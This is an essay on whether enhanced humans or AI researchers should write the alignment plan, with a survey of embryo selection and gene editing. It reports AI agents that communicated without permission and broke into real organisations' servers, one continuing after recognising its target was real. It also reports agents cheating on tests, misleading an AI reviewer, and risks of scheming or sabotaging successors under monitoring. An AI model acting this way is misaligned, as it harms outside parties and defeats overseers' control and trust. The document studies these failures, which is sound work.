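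Training in alignment may also have been too short. A first degree usually takes three or four years and a master's another two, and one commentator, who would welcome cognitive enhancement, doubts that anyone has tried an intensive alignment programme of that length. He suggests trying one before giving up on unenhanced humans.

MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed. Whoever ran it would have to pick out the few researchers able to recognise a safe solution from the many people with strong incentives to exaggerate, and be willing to reject every early proposal if all of them were bad. MIRI thinks too few people have the necessary judgement. If that is right, a large budget would mostly fund plausible papers. But a longer training programme might produce more people with that judgement, which MIRI's objection does not rule out.

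The history of alchemy, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate human overconfidence, can also support the opposite conclusion. The physicists who eventually turned one element into another succeeded because they had better instruments, better mathematics and a tradition of checking each other's work, not because they had better brains than the alchemists. The alchemists' science was immature, which in 1600 might have looked like a limit of human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity could survive centuries of mistakes about chemistry but cannot survive them about superintelligence. The question is then, again, how much people can learn from AI systems too weak to kill them.

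MIRI accepts that the work might take several generations of researchers, but thinks the world is very unlikely to have that long. A halt to AI development might provide the time. A halt long enough to raise a generation of enhanced children would also give ordinary researchers several decades, so a society that could enforce one would not have to choose between enhancement and ordinary research. The claim that humans cannot yet write an adequate plan would then be a reason to pursue both.

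A group can also solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over hundreds of journal articles. They did it by reasoning, without the trial and error that a one-shot problem rules out. However, the project's leader declared the proof complete in the early 1980s when it still had a serious gap, and two of his colleagues didn't publish a repair until 2004. A large group can therefore be wrong about whether it has finished, and a gap that lasts twenty years could be fatal in a plan that people can carry out only once.

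Some supporters of enhancing human intelligence accept that many brilliant people working together can achieve a great deal, as they did in the Manhattan Project, but think that one supergenius may matter more for alignment. That would be true if one person has to work out the whole missing idea, but nobody has shown that this is necessary.

### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents that it had meant to keep isolated began to work together and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation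 that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

OpenAI had warnings. An internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the leaders of the response to a related outage did not realise how significant the agents' communication was, and testing resumed. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected its own agents to it.

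These were mostly failures to use knowledge that OpenAI already had, and switching on a monitor or passing on a warning did not require superhuman intelligence. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it used on the models it sold to customers, and without its monitors of the models' reasoning. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

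Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Neither Anthropic nor the firm running the tests with it had noticed, although the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. However, one model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. A better network configuration would have prevented the attack, but the misconfiguration does not explain why the model continued.

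Both companies misjudged their own safeguards, which is a good reason to distrust a plan that relies on their judgement. It is only weak evidence that alignment is beyond human ability, because neither company was trying to align a superintelligence, and careful people of ordinary intelligence could have prevented most of the mistakes. Enhanced researchers might make fewer mistakes, but they could still misconfigure a network or fail to tell a colleague about an alert.

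OpenAI's findings about training are more relevant to the not-yet argument. During one training run, agents increasingly cheated by probing parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch, and the training reinforced this. AIs were already known to earn rewards in unintended ways, and OpenAI gives the old example of a game-playing agent that circled a boat-racing course collecting targets and never finished. In 2025, Shlegeris had cited such cheating as a problem that many people predicted years in advance. Yudkowsky answered that survival depends on what people do anticipate, not on what they could have anticipated. The incident partly supports both of them, since the general problem was well known but OpenAI was still unprepared for the form it took.

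*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The criticism would be fair if OpenAI were only repairing its test environments, since present training methods evidently do not give models reliable aims. But OpenAI is also changing its training, for example by rewarding agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Yudkowsky and Shlegeris disagree about whether such remedies will still work on much more capable systems, and the incident cannot settle that question.

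The investigation itself showed some strain on human oversight. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine in a short time, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Lacking time to read the evidence is different from being unable to understand it, but in both cases a reviewer has to trust someone else's summary. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what drove the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The gradualists are counting on this kind of learning from survivable failures.

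In late August, OpenAI was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios. It was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had given it more evidence about how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This partly supports the gradualists, since a developer changed course after a failure. But OpenAI took these precautions after the break-in, and could do so only because the failure was survivable.

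## Whether AI systems could write the plan instead

People could leave much of alignment research to AI systems. OpenAI's alignment team was pursuing this idea under the name "superalignment" before it was disbanded. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as getting AIs to do "our alignment homework" and say they still hear versions of it. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in delegated in a similar way, leaving much of the analysis to AI agents because they had more transcripts than they could read. With alignment research, people would have to know whether to believe the AI systems' answer.

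### How delegation would work

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describe a typical version of the plan before criticising it. Their version is roughly as follows.

1. Developers build an AI research agent, Agent 0, that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that it is not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
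2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align a somewhat more capable successor, Agent 1.
3. The humans and agents combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers put Agent 1 to work, and it helps to assess Agent 2.
5. The cycle repeats with more and more capable agents until one of them is a superintelligence.

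In the early rounds, humans choose the research questions and judge what the results mean. Later, agents invent methods and write more of the assessments, while humans act like a funding body reading reports on its grants.

Delegating the work to AI systems could produce an enormous amount of research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines the equivalent of 10,000 of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed. In six months they would do 50,000 researcher-years of work, but no single line of thought could last longer than five researcher-years. That limit matters if alignment depends on ideas that must build on one another. The essay accepts that this could be a problem and suggests that the AI systems might help arrange a short pause.

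In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives a more detailed defence. He uses "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product") to mean an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, and a weaker system should be no harder to make safe. Anyone who could align a superintelligence unaided could therefore build an alignment MVP too, and would probably align the superintelligence faster with its help. People who could not align a superintelligence unaided might still be able to build an alignment MVP.

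This is a good reason to try the smaller task first, but it doesn't show that present-day humans can do it. Carlsmith thinks they have a real chance, but he describes several ways they could fail. People might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, the AI systems might scheme, or developers might provide too little time, data, staff or computing power. He says this last, practical danger worries him more directly than the idea that alignment is too hard to automate in principle.

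### The induction argument

One alignment researcher has compared delegation to proof by induction. A mathematician can prove that something is true of every whole number by showing that it is true of the first (the base case), and that if it is true of one number, it is also true of the next (the step). In delegation, the claim is that if people can trust Agent 0, and every trustworthy agent can help to produce a trustworthy successor, then people can trust every later agent, including a superintelligence that no human could have aligned directly.

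The same researcher thinks the base case already holds, because he considers Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to be aligned. An Anthropic researcher answered that current models seem quite well aligned, but the company still relies extensively on people to catch problems. The base case also requires Agent 0 to be able to do useful alignment research, and to do it honestly when nobody can check every step.

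*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* sets a fairly low bar for the first agent, which would probably only need to follow instructions reliably on research projects lasting about a year. People would not need to trust it with unlimited power, a standard that most humans would fail. Even the lower bar may be some way off. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when given an impossible coding task. The test is harsh, but an alignment researcher may well meet impossible tasks and ought to report them.

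It is not obvious how a weaker agent could train a stronger one. The essay suggests that many agents able to do 12-month projects could together grade one agent attempting a 24-month project. They could also ask it hard forecasting questions about past events while withholding the answers. Because the graders would know what happened, they could grade forecasts they could not have made themselves.

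For the step to work, Agent N must find a way to align Agent N+1, and people must have good reason to believe it has succeeded. People must also be able to assess Agent N+1's own research, or the series stops there.

The size of the gap between one model and the next also matters. The Anthropic researcher worries that AI progress is exponential and that this gap therefore keeps widening, making each successor harder to oversee. Another participant replied that this depends on the unit of measurement, since the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line. He thought the gap had stayed roughly constant when measured by ratings from head-to-head comparisons of models, like those used in chess. Neither measure shows whether oversight is getting harder at a growing rate, because nobody has a unit for how much harder one system is to oversee than another.

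Induction could also work against people. A misaligned Agent 3 could align Agent 4 with its own aims instead of its developers' aims, and leave seizing power to its more capable successors. The Anthropic researcher considers this kind of sabotage the main danger, and thinks it could be as simple as reversing the sign of some experimental results. Another researcher replied that cross-checks and planted tests would force an agent to plan much more to avoid being caught, and that monitors might notice the planning.

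### Whether people could check the work

Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't check whether an AI's alignment proposal was safe or effective. They argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people also lack the correct answers needed to train an AI specifically for alignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes a passage from the book in which they add that an honest AI of merely human ability would say that it couldn't solve the problem either. They think an AI able to solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay replies that no single system has to be a genius, because thousands of agents doing year-long projects could achieve more together than any genius could.

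To support the objection, Yudkowsky said that people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good by using evidence and reasoning) had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment. Although both men were honest, onlookers could not tell who was right. People who let AI systems write the plan would have to judge between arguments from something like aliens, which might be lying.

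The usual answer is that checking is often much easier than inventing. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes a search, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. It took Einstein to think of general relativity, but many less gifted physicists could test its predictions. A person can therefore recognise some solutions they could never have found, and the question is how much alignment research is like this.

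Carlsmith thinks some types of research are easier to check than others. The easiest to check is research that aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Ordinary science is harder because researchers have to interpret their results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments, and humans have a good record of doing so. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this group. What he calls conceptual research is the hardest to check because people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is his main example, and he thinks some alignment work, including overall strategies and safety cases, resembles it. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano was largely conceptual. Even Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because people can see whether a result in that field is good.

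Carlsmith's proposal follows from this division. Developers would first automate experimental research, then use a great deal of it to improve their methods for checking conceptual research. For example, they could train an AI without showing it some recent results in string theory. They would then ask physicists from other fields to recover those results with the AI's help, using various methods of supervising it. In one method, two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. If physicists using a given method kept reaching the right answers, the developers would have some reason to trust that method on questions whose answers they did not know.

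The proposal is sensible, but its weak point is generalizing from physics to alignment. A method that works where people can eventually compare answers might fail where they never can. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run on philosophy-like questions, and he is only cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP would not require a major conceptual advance.

When people review each other's research, they also rely on trust in the author. A reviewer who trusts a colleague to be trying her best can look for honest mistakes instead of searching every line for sabotage. With an AI, that trust would have to come from studying its behaviour and its inner workings. A scheming AI could corrupt the behavioural evidence or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that the first AIs that are capable researchers will not be schemers, or that developers will detect and prevent scheming.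 A third option is to get useful work from schemers under strict controls, which he finds frightening and would want to be temporary.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that delegation could fail even if no agent schemed. During training, people reward research that looks right to them, so the errors that survive tend to be those reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file in a way that reveals to the model being tested that the file tests for scheming. A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to appear to hold a ball, which human graders could not distinguish from actually holding one.

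Combining the evidence is also difficult, because tests can fail together. If three tests each miss a scheming model one time in ten and their misses are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if half of each test's misses have the same cause, such as the model realising that it is being tested, all three will miss it at least once in twenty cases. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods of supervision have no good solution to this problem.

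AI systems will also do research on making AI more capable. One commenter on the forum version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggested that this research may be easier to automate than safety research because it has better feedback. If so, delegating research to AI systems could speed up the arrival of superintelligence more than it speeds up the work of making it safe.

### What automated researchers have achieved

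In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested AI agents as researchers on ten failures that people already knew how to measure. These included deception, flattery of users' false beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. The agents could see what the others had tried but not the test questions.

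The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

For instance, a model that rose from 40% to 70% had made half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the shares from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean (multiplying *n* shares and taking the *n*th root), so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

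The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not worked towards, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly persisted when another AI questioned the models over several turns of conversation. When the agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not affect their results.

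Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct contest. The humans submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is more likely to have been raised by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved safety without damaging the model's other abilities. The experiment is better evidence that agents can try many methods cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher cost $150.

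Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its method. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. But the agents, the reviewer and the judge that confirmed suspected cases were all copies of Opus 4.8, so any blind spot they shared could have hidden more cheating.

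One of the study's experiments resembles a single step of the induction. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index of AI ability. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit measured only the failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

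Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

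The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never received an acceptance. They mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings rather than rethinking the research.

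The study included only two papers, so it cannot give a reliable success rate. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. When one project was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared, so the result does not seem limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. Developers are already making larger claims. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the release's 81-page safety document.

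The agents probably succeeded in Chen and colleagues' study and failed in the other because Chen and colleagues had already decided what counted as success. They chose the ten failures and checked that the tests measured them. The agents then had to find a training method that raised the score, which they could do by trying one method after another. A difference between models cannot explain the results, because both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8.

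Even if agents completely removed all ten failures, an adequate plan for superintelligence would still need good grounds for thinking that there was no eleventh. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days without supervision. A plan must also specify how to recover from a mistake and what the superintelligence is for, and these tests covered neither. Writing such a plan is more like the task Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, except that there are no original authors who already know a good answer.

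### Comparing the two meta-plans

Carlsmith includes enhanced humans among the alternatives to delegation, in case neither present-day humans nor an alignment MVP could finish the job. Their great advantage is that they would probably start with human values. But most methods of enhancement would take a long time to develop, and enhanced people would still think at roughly biological speed. Uploading is the exception, because an uploaded brain could run fast and be copied. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement but thinks relying on it would be unwise, because he doubts that the world will hold back AI for long enough. If it could, he thinks enhanced humans might be preferable to AIs as researchers, depending on the details.

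He also asks why enhanced humans would succeed if an alignment MVP had failed. Greater trust in the humans would not explain it, because an alignment MVP is by definition safe. It is also by definition at least as good at alignment research as the best living experts, and developers could run many copies of it. If all that trustworthy research were not enough, more of the same quality probably wouldn't be either. Enhanced humans would have to be better than the best experts in some way that more copies and greater speed could not make up for.

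Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer, because they hope enhancement will produce people who no longer mistake a promising idea for a solution. A million researchers with the same tendency to fool themselves might all accept the same bad proposal. This answer works only if enhancement improves judgement as well as problem-solving, and it would also be a reason to want AI with better judgement. The case for enhancement is stronger if developers have a capable AI researcher but cannot establish that it is safe, a situation Carlsmith's question does not cover.

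Yudkowsky has summed up his advice to humanity as "back off and augment". He does not believe that people today can solve alignment with a clever theory, or by experimenting on weak systems and hoping that the results carry over. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked him how augmented humans would solve it, if not in one of those ways. He replied that they could solve it however they liked, and that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further.

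In his reply, he says who should write the plan but not what it would contain. Every meta-plan has this gap, and a supporter of delegation could just as easily say that the AI will think of something. But Kosoy's question does expose a weakness. If the problem is hard to solve with either theory or safe experiments, greater intelligence helps only by making one of them work better, and nobody knows how much better it would have to work.

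Some critics go further and call human enhancement a worse version of OpenAI's approach, with enhanced humans in place of AI. Developers can copy an AI, monitor it constantly and retrain it, but few people would accept doing this to humans. One critic argued that if enhanced people could be relied on to keep good values, supervising AI should be comparatively easy too. Both approaches involve trusting a complicated mind that nobody can fully analyse.

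Defenders of enhancement answer that it starts with people whose values are presumably acceptable and tries to make them more intelligent, which is a problem for biology. Delegating the plan to AI systems that are presumably intelligent enough would still require giving them acceptable values, which is the alignment problem again. One defender added that training teaches a model to produce good answers, but the process that produces them may have nothing to do with caring about people. Humans at least start with some concern for others, though it might not survive great changes to their brains. Yudkowsky and Soares think the changes could be modest. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that enhanced researchers would need only enough intelligence to design a superintelligence, not to be anything like one.

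This difference in starting point is an advantage for enhancement that the comparison with OpenAI's approach understates. But it matters most if the main danger is that the AI doing the research has bad motives. If the main danger is an honest mistake that no reviewer can see, enhanced humans would have an advantage only to the extent that they made fewer such mistakes or caught more of them.

People could also use AI to help with the biology of making humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to the enhanced humans. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI needs to understand fewer dangerous subjects for this than for alignment research, which involves human psychology, computer security and AI design. He still thought that an AI capable of making adults more intelligent would probably kill everyone. He and Soares have since written more hopefully that AI carefully targeted at biotechnology might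 speed up the work. Carlsmith points out that today's leading models have already learned about the dangerous subjects from the internet, so developers would have to train a quite different kind of system to get the full safety benefit of an AI that doesn't understand them.

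## How human intelligence could be raised, by how much and how soon

IQ tests have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above average is an IQ of 205. No test can measure an IQ that high, because test makers set scores by comparing people with one another, and they would have nobody to compare such a person with. Some companies already offer parents a way to raise a child's expected IQ by a few points. The methods that might do much more depend on technology that nobody has yet made work in humans.

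### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic often ends up with several embryos and transfers one to the womb. A company can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of gene variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Researchers estimate the variants' effects in genome-wide association studies, where they look for variants that are slightly more common in people who do well on cognitive tests.

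The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R² / 2),

where n is the number of embryos, E(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. In the whole population, the part of IQ that the score predicts has a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Embryos from the same couple vary less. Only half of a population's genetic variance lies within families, which is why the formula halves R². The best embryo in the batch should be E(n) of these smaller standard deviations above the couple's average.

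For ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points. Each extra embryo adds less, so twenty would give about 6 points and a hundred about 8. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculates that choosing among ten embryos could add about ten months of schooling, but another ten months would take a thousand embryos.

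Published estimates differ mainly because they put different values of R² into much the same calculation.

| Predictor | Variation explained | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Scores available in 2019 | 3–4% (implied) | 3 points |
| Example above | 10% | 5 points |
| Upper limit from sibling studies | 14% | 6 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 19% | 7 points |
| Upper limit from earlier genetic studies | 33% | 9 points |
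| Perfect prediction from genes | 50% | 11.5 points |

The highest figure comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which assumes that parents could identify the embryo with the best genes for intelligence. No genetic score could do that then or can do it now. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the scores of the time to estimate a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos, a typical number, and 3 points from choosing among ten, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, had also estimated a gain of about 3 points with the best score of 2016, and at most 9 points with any score based on common genetic variants.

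The formula accounts for the similarity of siblings but not for upbringing. If educated parents pass on certain gene variants and also fill the house with books, an association study may attribute the effect of the books to the variants. That part of the score is useless for choosing between embryos that will grow up in the same house. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that companies therefore have to test their scores on pairs of siblings. If a fifth of a score's correlation with IQ came from upbringing, the 5 points in the example would shrink to 4. Gusev takes his upper limit of 14% from a large sibling study, and the scores available to him reached only 4.9%.

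Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, appears to have passed Gusev's limit. In September 2026, its founder advertised a difference of 14 IQ points, which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, or 7 points. Nucleus says its genetic score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings, after adjusting for the unreliability of the short test it used. When people retake that test, their two results have a correlation of only about 0.6, and a genetic score cannot predict the part of a result that is due to chance. Without the adjustment, the 19% would be about 11%. Gusev's limit and the company's claim could therefore both be right, if the tests behind his figure were similarly unreliable.

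The National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, found that Nucleus had failed to show that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ in a group. Freedom Bunker reports that Nucleus said it would appeal. The finding is compatible with an average gain of 7 points. Even with that gain, if siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the embryo with the highest predicted IQ of ten would have only about a 70% chance of growing up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling.

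In practice, most parents would gain less. Many couples get only two or three viable embryos from a cycle of IVF, according to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026). With two embryos, choosing by even the Nucleus score would add less than 3 IQ points. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that polygenic scores also work best for people who resemble those in the original studies, and Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry.

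Several companies sell these predictions in the United States, where the rules are permissive. Herasight screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Nucleus still offered intelligence predictions in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Britain bans selecting embryos for cognitive traits. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening unproven and advised clinics not to use it yet. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* collects similar warnings from other professional societies.

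A small gain in average intelligence can greatly increase the number of exceptional people. If a whole population gained 7 points and its spread stayed the same, nearly six times as many people would reach the level that one in 10,000 reaches now. But only about one in 30 billion births would produce someone at Benson-Tilsen's target. The effect on a real population would be much smaller, since IVF accounts for only 2.8% of American births.

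### Repeated selection and gene editing

Selection would be far more powerful if a laboratory could repeat it without waiting decades for children to grow up. In *iterated embryo selection*, scientists would take stem cells from high-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, so each generation would take months.

The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but have not managed this in humans. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs. After fertilisation, about 9% developed for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection* quotes median forecasts of 2033 and 2036 for the first birth from eggs or sperm derived from stem cells. It also cites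 surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think approval could rise quickly, as it did for IVF after the first birth in 1978.

Benson-Tilsen prefers to select among cells that have gone through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, without making an embryo each time. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he guesses that if somebody develops the necessary cell technique, this could produce a genome ten standard deviations above average on a polygenic score in a few months, for roughly $100,000. The best public score he found explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ, so ten standard deviations on the score should give about 10 × √0.12, or 3.5, standard deviations in IQ. He rounds this down to 3.3, or about 50 IQ points.

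A gain of 50 points would be extraordinary, but for the child of average parents it is only about halfway to Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations. Reaching that target with the same amount of selection would require a score that explains about half of all variation in IQ (since √0.49 is 0.7). Part of the 12% may also reflect upbringing. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is giving laboratory-made cells the right chemical marks. Eggs and sperm carry these marks, which influence which genes an embryo switches on, and nobody fully understands how to reproduce the ones needed for healthy development.

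Gene editing would write the desired variants directly into an embryo's DNA. A contributor to *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* estimated in 2023 that a few hundred edits to one cell could make someone more intelligent than any human who has ever lived, provided researchers knew enough of the variants that affect intelligence. Those variants are hard to identify because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so one that correlates with IQ may only sit near the one that affects it. This does little harm in embryo selection, because the embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, but editing the wrong variant gains nothing. If each correct edit added a quarter of an IQ point, 200 edits would add 50 points if all were correct, but only 20 if 40% were.

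Editing tools also damage DNA. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has criticized the enhancement route at length, thinks making many reliable edits at once remains a major challenge. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, in whom he had tried to change a single gene. A court later sent him to prison. A 2020 survey of national rules found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, a few with exceptions. The US Congress has repeatedly barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials.

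### Whether gene effects keep adding up

A polygenic score adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each genetic variant, whatever other variants a person has. This works fairly well within the normal range. Predictions of IQs above 300, which Millidge describes as a typical hope for repeated selection, depend on this also working for combinations of variants that no human has ever had.

Enthusiasts point out that breeders have made chickens dozens of standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, which suggests that a species can contain far more usable genetic variation than any one animal shows. But breeders weigh each generation before choosing the parents of the next, so they find out when a combination goes wrong. A laboratory that ran ten rounds of selection on cells would learn nothing about the results until the first children grew up. Intelligence may also be more like running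 speed, which the mechanics of the body limit, than like weight.

Existing data cannot settle whether better genetic scores keep their usual effect on IQ far above the average. If the effect were halved beyond three standard deviations above average, a genome with a predicted IQ of 205 would produce an IQ of about 175. Half a million typical people would include fewer than 700 above that level, and the 13-question test Nucleus relied on could not reliably identify them. Millidge thinks researchers would not know what to expect at these levels, much as AI developers don't when they scale up a model.

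Even supporters of enhancement expect limits. Hänni argues in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* that brain volume is hard to increase by much, and that the gene pool contains a limited stock of variants that raise intelligence. Once people had combined those, they would have to design new ones, which he expects to be very hard. A reply to his note suggests that enhancement would reach a ceiling fairly quickly and might stay there for decades.

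Evolution gives another reason for caution. If a simple change could make people more intelligent without any drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and thinks people can get around it, because some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that used more energy would have been a serious handicap when food was scarce, but would hardly be one today. Other drawbacks, including any effects on character, might be harder to notice.

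These doubts are much stronger for a gain of seven standard deviations than for a gain of three. A child with an IQ of 150 would resemble many people whom psychologists have tested and followed through their lives.

### Enhancing adults

Enhanced adults could start work much sooner than edited children. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing the genes of adult brain cells could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations. The editing tools would have to reach a vast number of cells, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect in childhood. If such a gain were possible in people who are already exceptional, a few of them could come close to his target. The contributor who was very hopeful about editing one embryonic cell considers editing adult brain cells extremely unpromising.

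In *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a dialogue about enhancing alignment researchers, the participants agree that most techniques people try don't work, except stimulants, which help many people concentrate. One of them thinks that weak electrical stimulation of the brain probably does nothing and that other supplements mainly help people with a deficiency. He is more hopeful about using ultrasound to alter brain activity, but the equipment is expensive and early trials would probably be for patients with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease.

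A brain-computer interface records signals from neurons through electrodes and can also send signals back. By early 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink had put implants with about a thousand electrodes into about twenty people, mostly to let paralysed patients control computers. Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million connections, and says that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Even with enough connections, nobody would know what a computer should do with the signals to make someone a better philosopher. He therefore sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, and letting the neurons learn to use the link. Some readers of his survey are more optimistic about connecting brains to computers, though one expects memory and calculation to be much easier to add than critical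 thinking.

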